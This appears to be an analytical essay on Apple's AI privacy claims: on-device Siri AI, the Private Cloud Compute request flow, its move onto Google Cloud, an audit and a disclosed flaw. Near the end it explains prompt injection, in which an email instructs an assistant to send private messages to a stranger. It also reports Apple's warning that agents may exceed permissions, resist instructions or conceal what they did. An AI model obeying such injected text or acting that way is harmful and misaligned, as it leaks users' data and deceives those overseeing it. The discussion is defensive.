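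Ben Lovejoy, a writer at 9to5Mac, argued in November 2024 that the privacy would be worth the wait. He was less sure in *Privacy may still be Apple's savior* (Lovejoy, 2026). He conceded that users had grown more frustrated and that Apple had lost goodwill, but thought privacy might yet rescue its reputation in AI. The Next Web argued that a company that is best at hardware can sensibly build devices that run AI well and license a leading model from another company. That makes sense for Apple, but it also means that on-device AI alone was not enough for the assistant Apple wanted to sell.

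IDC saw a different benefit, which is that Apple has data about its users going back many years, while ChatGPT and Claude have only recently begun to gather such context. Federighi's argument implies that the user's iPhone has this data, rather than Apple. Either way, a new Siri can start with years of messages and photos that a rival would have to ask for. IDC was judging by what Apple had shown, though, and Apple released Siri AI cautiously, as a preview with a waiting list.

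### Whether Siri has to be the smartest

John Ternus has since argued that Siri does not need to be the most intelligent AI, because its biggest advantage lies elsewhere. Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* reported his argument on October 16, 2026, six weeks after he became chief executive. Joswiak made a similar point that week, saying that Apple built its AI for regular users and not to resemble the tools that Silicon Valley's "lunatic fringe" admires, according to AppleInsider's *Joswiak* (2026).

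For many requests, such as the one about the daughter's play, they are right. On-device AI can do well at finding things, short summaries, dictation and reminders. These tasks involve personal data and don't need the world's best model.

The case is weaker for an assistant that acts on the user's behalf. With access to someone's mail and calendar, it can learn what they want, but it still has to plan the steps and carry them out correctly, and mistakes do more harm when it can send messages or change bookings. Ordinary people also ask for help with contracts, medical letters and tax forms, which requires both their own documents and a very capable model. Ternus's argument gives them no reason to accept less.

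Ternus may want more from AI than this argument requires. About three weeks later, reports emerged that he had urged Federighi in a private meeting to be more ambitious about AI. Levytam also reported that Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri's engineering and had introduced Siri AI in June, was considering his future.

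## How Apple extends the promise to servers, including Google's

The fourth step of Federighi's argument is that a server can protect personal data about as well as a phone does, and that outsiders can check this. He acknowledged in 2024 that end-to-end encryption can't provide this protection, because the server has to read a request to answer it.

When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024, its engineers explained how an ordinary AI service can expose personal data without anyone at the company intending harm. Equipment that directs traffic might record thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot a fault. An administrator might copy personal data while backing up a server during an outage, and criminals who steal that administrator's password can take anything it gives them access to. A software update might start logging data the company has promised not to record,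 without outsiders noticing. Apple wanted to make such lapses technically impossible, or at least very hard to hide.

### One request, from phone to deletion

Suppose someone asks for a summary of a long document, and the phone passes the job to PCC.

1. The phone puts together a request, which contains the prompt, the relevant personal data and the choice of model.
2. The phone gets a short list of available servers from a load balancer, the equipment that spreads work among them. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and the phone shows that it may use the service with a single-use token that Apple can validate but can't link to a person.
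3. The phone checks each server on the list. Every server has a certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and an attestation containing cryptographic fingerprints of all its code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprints don't match a release in Apple's public log, the phone rules that server out.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. The load balancer doesn't have the keys.
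5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server deletes the user's data. It also recycles the memory it uses for such data from time to time, in case anything is left over. Each time it restarts, its security chip creates new random keys for its storage, which makes anything written there earlier unreadable.

### The five requirements

Apple's engineers set five requirements for this design. The first, stateless computation, requires a server to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even for debugging. Nobody at Apple should be able to see the data while the server is processing it.

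An enforceable guarantee is one that the technology itself imposes, whatever the staff do. It works only if someone can analyze every component it depends on. Apple keeps the number of those components small by withholding the keys from all the others.

No privileged runtime access means that Apple's engineers have no special way to access the servers, even during an emergency. Apple left out the remote-control and debugging tools that data centers normally use. Staff can't add them to a running server, because it accepts only code that Apple approved in advance. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of logs and measurements can leave them.

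Non-targetability means that an attacker can't target one person's data without attacking the system broadly. Since the load balancer has no information identifying the user, it can't steer a politician's requests to a compromised server. Limiting the number of servers that can decrypt each request also helps. If PCC had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 50 of them (both numbers are invented), one compromised server could decrypt at most 0.5 percent of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose.

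Verifiable transparency means researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same version. Apple promised to publish every production release, some of the source code and a simulated PCC server that runs on a Mac. It gave itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so phones may connect to servers running a version that no outsider has examined yet. But Apple can't hide that version later, because removing an entry from the log would leave a trace.

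Users still have to trust Apple's phone software, which checks the servers. They also have to trust the server code, because the log can show which code a server is running but not whether that code has mistakes. People who keep their data on an iPhone already rely on Apple's phone software, so the extra risk is mainly in the servers.

### Moving onto Google's machines

On June 8, 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud so that it could run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its largest model, on Nvidia chips. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the model derives from a version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Google licenses to Apple for about $1 billion a year.

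Apple kept the five requirements but needed new ways to meet them. It had built PCC on its own chips and photographed the parts of each server before sealing it. But Google owns the machines in its data centers and employs the people who can physically access them.

Apple's first new protection is confidential computing, which Google also uses for Private AI Compute. Here, Intel's processors and Nvidia's Blackwell chips isolate virtual machines, or simulated computers, from the host software that runs them, according to Google Cloud's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

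NVIDIA claims that with this technology no one, "not even the system's builders," can look at people's conversations. Apple is more cautious. When Ivan Krstić, its vice president of security engineering, presented the system at a conference that June, Apple's position was that confidential computing is not enough by itself, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). For example, someone who controls the host may be able to infer protected data from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. Apple therefore requires the host software to meet the same standards of transparency and restricted access as its own software. Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software that outsiders can inspect.

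The hardware ledger guards against tampering in the supply chain. A genuine Nvidia chip can pass an authenticity test even if someone has modified the machine around it. So Apple keeps a record of all the Google hardware in PCC, and nobody can secretly delete or rewrite an entry. The ledger's reliability depends on the inspection behind each entry, and Apple's announcement does not explain how it inspects Google's machines.

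For any component that could leak user data, Apple also requires at least two independent roots of trust from different vendors. A root of trust is the component that starts a chain of security checks, so nothing earlier in the chain can check it. If Google's Titan security chip were the only root, a flaw in it could make altered software look genuine. If an attacker had an independent 1 percent chance of subverting each of two roots, the chance of subverting both would be 1 in 10,000. A second root doesn't protect against a mistake in the approved software, because both roots would correctly confirm that the server was running that software.

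Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, called the design a solution to "a business dependency problem," since Apple needed Google's technology. He is probably right about the motive, but the design could still work. He raised a more serious objection when he asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple.

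If the design works, Google has nothing readable to hand over. Google also can't install software that collects the data, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. A government could instead order Apple to approve an altered version. The public log would then be the main safeguard, since the altered version would have to appear there before phones would use it. InfoQ noted that Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses, so users can't tell which governments might try.

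### Federighi's defense

Federighi and three colleagues took questions from reporters on the day of the announcement. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers," he said, according to *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026). He added that Apple never stores people's requests and that those requests are "never accessible to anyone."

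Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) reported that he also presented Apple's architecture as completely different from Gemini's. In Apple's design, a program on the phone called the system orchestrator coordinates work among the phone's own model, several server models and an Apple service that looks up facts. Mike Rockwell promised that Siri would not show people ads based on what it had learned about them.

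Privacy depends on whether anyone can get at the data, so Federighi's remark about the models has little to do with it. Google already runs Gemini on sealed servers in Private AI Compute, and Apple could run a unique model on a server that kept every request. On access to data, Federighi went further than Apple's engineers, who wrote the same day that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. They did not say which protections would be missing at first.

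### After the announcement

Apple promised to publish all the software for PCC on Google Cloud, give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode and update its security guide later in 2026. There is little public evidence that it has done so. Apple's security research blog had no follow-up by mid-July. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded edits to the guide in July and August. According to ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* (2026), the July edit explained eight design principles in more detail but did not reflect a change to the system. ConductAtlas did not describe either edit as adding Google Cloud.

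The delay matters because Apple's signature and the public log protect against different things. Sebastien Marineau-Mes, another Apple executive at the press session, told reporters that Apple's devices are allowed to connect only to software that Apple has signed. That stops Google from substituting its own software. Only publication lets outsiders catch a mistake by Apple or a change in its intentions. Sullivan wrote in June that until Apple opened the Google arrangement to inspection, its security would rest largely on Apple's word. Federighi had said in 2024 that users should not have to rely on a company's word.

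In July, Apple began asking users for permission before some features sent data to Google Cloud. The notice appeared in the shape-generation tools of Apple's office apps on iOS 26 and in its Freeform drawing app on the test version of iOS 27, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026), which drew on a 9to5Mac report. Users could allow the transfer once or always. The data was typically just a typed prompt or the image being edited.

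The notice appeared in iOS 26, so some ordinary users were apparently sending data to Google while Apple was still phasing in its protections. According to MacDailyNews's summary of the notice, Google may not train on the data or keep it long-term. That is a weaker promise than the one Apple's engineers made, because Apple wouldn't need to forbid Google to keep data it couldn't read. Perhaps Apple just wanted simple wording. The notice also partly reverses Federighi's 2024 position that people should not have to think about where a feature runs, but it gives them a choice that the original PCC did not.

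### An audit and a flaw

Apple pays for audits of how it prepares PCC servers, and it publishes a report every quarter on the preceding 12 months. In the June 2026 report, EY (2026) found that Apple's controls had been effective in the year to April 30. The controls include five checks that each server must pass before it gets a certificate.

This audit covers only a small part of Federighi's claim. As Apple acknowledges, the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. The auditor also did not examine the physical security that three outside companies provide for some PCC sites. The report describes servers with Apple's chips, and the audit period ended before Apple announced the move to Google. The report's terms also bar the general public from relying on it.

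Security researcher Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of Sentry, tested PCC more directly. He found a flaw in its server software and received $150,000 from Apple, as Amir (2026) reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. According to MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information.

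The flaw put usage data at risk, such as the length of requests and response times, which could help an attacker identify users. It did not expose the text of requests or answers, according to ThreatCluster. Apple has fixed the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) rates its severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10, and does not list it among flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Phones would have accepted servers with this flaw, because the servers were running exactly the software Apple had approved. So "never accessible to anyone" is too strong a description of any system that people have to program. But Selmanaj found the flaw by using the simulated server Apple had released for this purpose. With an ordinary cloud AI service, he would have had no copy of the server software to examine.

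### Who checks the code

Most iPhone owners could not have found that flaw. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code. He still welcomed Apple's openness because it helps researchers and regulators check the company's claims.

Federighi had already conceded in 2024 that ordinary customers depend on experts. This is less of a weakness because one competent researcher can find a flaw on behalf of every user, but researchers have to keep looking. They have more to examine in PCC on Google Cloud than in the original PCC, including chips and software from several companies.

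### When the assistant misuses its access

Prompt injection is a harder problem for Federighi. An AI model receives the user's instructions in the same stream as the text of emails, web pages and documents, and it can mistake part of that text for an instruction. An email might contain an instruction to find a private message and send it to a stranger. Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta." Sullivan explains it as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out.

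Apple's June 2026 demonstration of Siri had all three. When asked to plan a party for a World Cup match, Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation with the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Sullivan that autonomous agents "significantly expand the attack surface for prompt injection."

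PCC can't prevent this, even if every part of it works. The phone could verify the server and encrypt the request, and the server could delete everything, but the reply might still contain an instruction to send a private message to the wrong person. Keeping the model on the phone would not solve the problem either, so the objection applies to Federighi's third step as well as his fourth.

It doesn't show that cloud AI services are safer. Those with the same access are open to the same attack, and many also keep the data. But Federighi's argument encourages people to give an assistant more personal context because the system is private, and the more they give it, the more a successful attacker can steal. Requiring the user to approve every outgoing message would help, but it would be slightly less convenient, and people may stop reading what they approve.

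On November 2, 2026, Ternus called agentic capabilities "promising tools for users" but said people must be fully aware of the access they grant (Herrera, 2026, *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate,’ causing unintended consequences*). According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), Apple wants to offer such tools in Siri AI, but only once it is sure users understand the risks. Siri AI can already carry out several steps in response to a request, so Ternus presumably meant assistants that act more independently.

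The next day, Apple warned investors in its annual filing that AI agents may exceed their permissions, resist instructions or conceal what they have done. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Apple thinks this is.

Waiting is sensible, but users' understanding is a poor test of whether an agent is safe. Someone can understand prompt injection and still not know which emails will contain it. Apple designed PCC on the principle that technical limits protect people better than promises, and an agent needs similar limits on what it can read, send and buy.

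Apple may not wait long. A week after Ternus spoke, MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was exploring an agentic Siri for iOS 28. This version of Siri would remember a user's goal and keep working toward it without a new command for each step, so it would have many more chances to read a malicious message before the user checked what it was doing.
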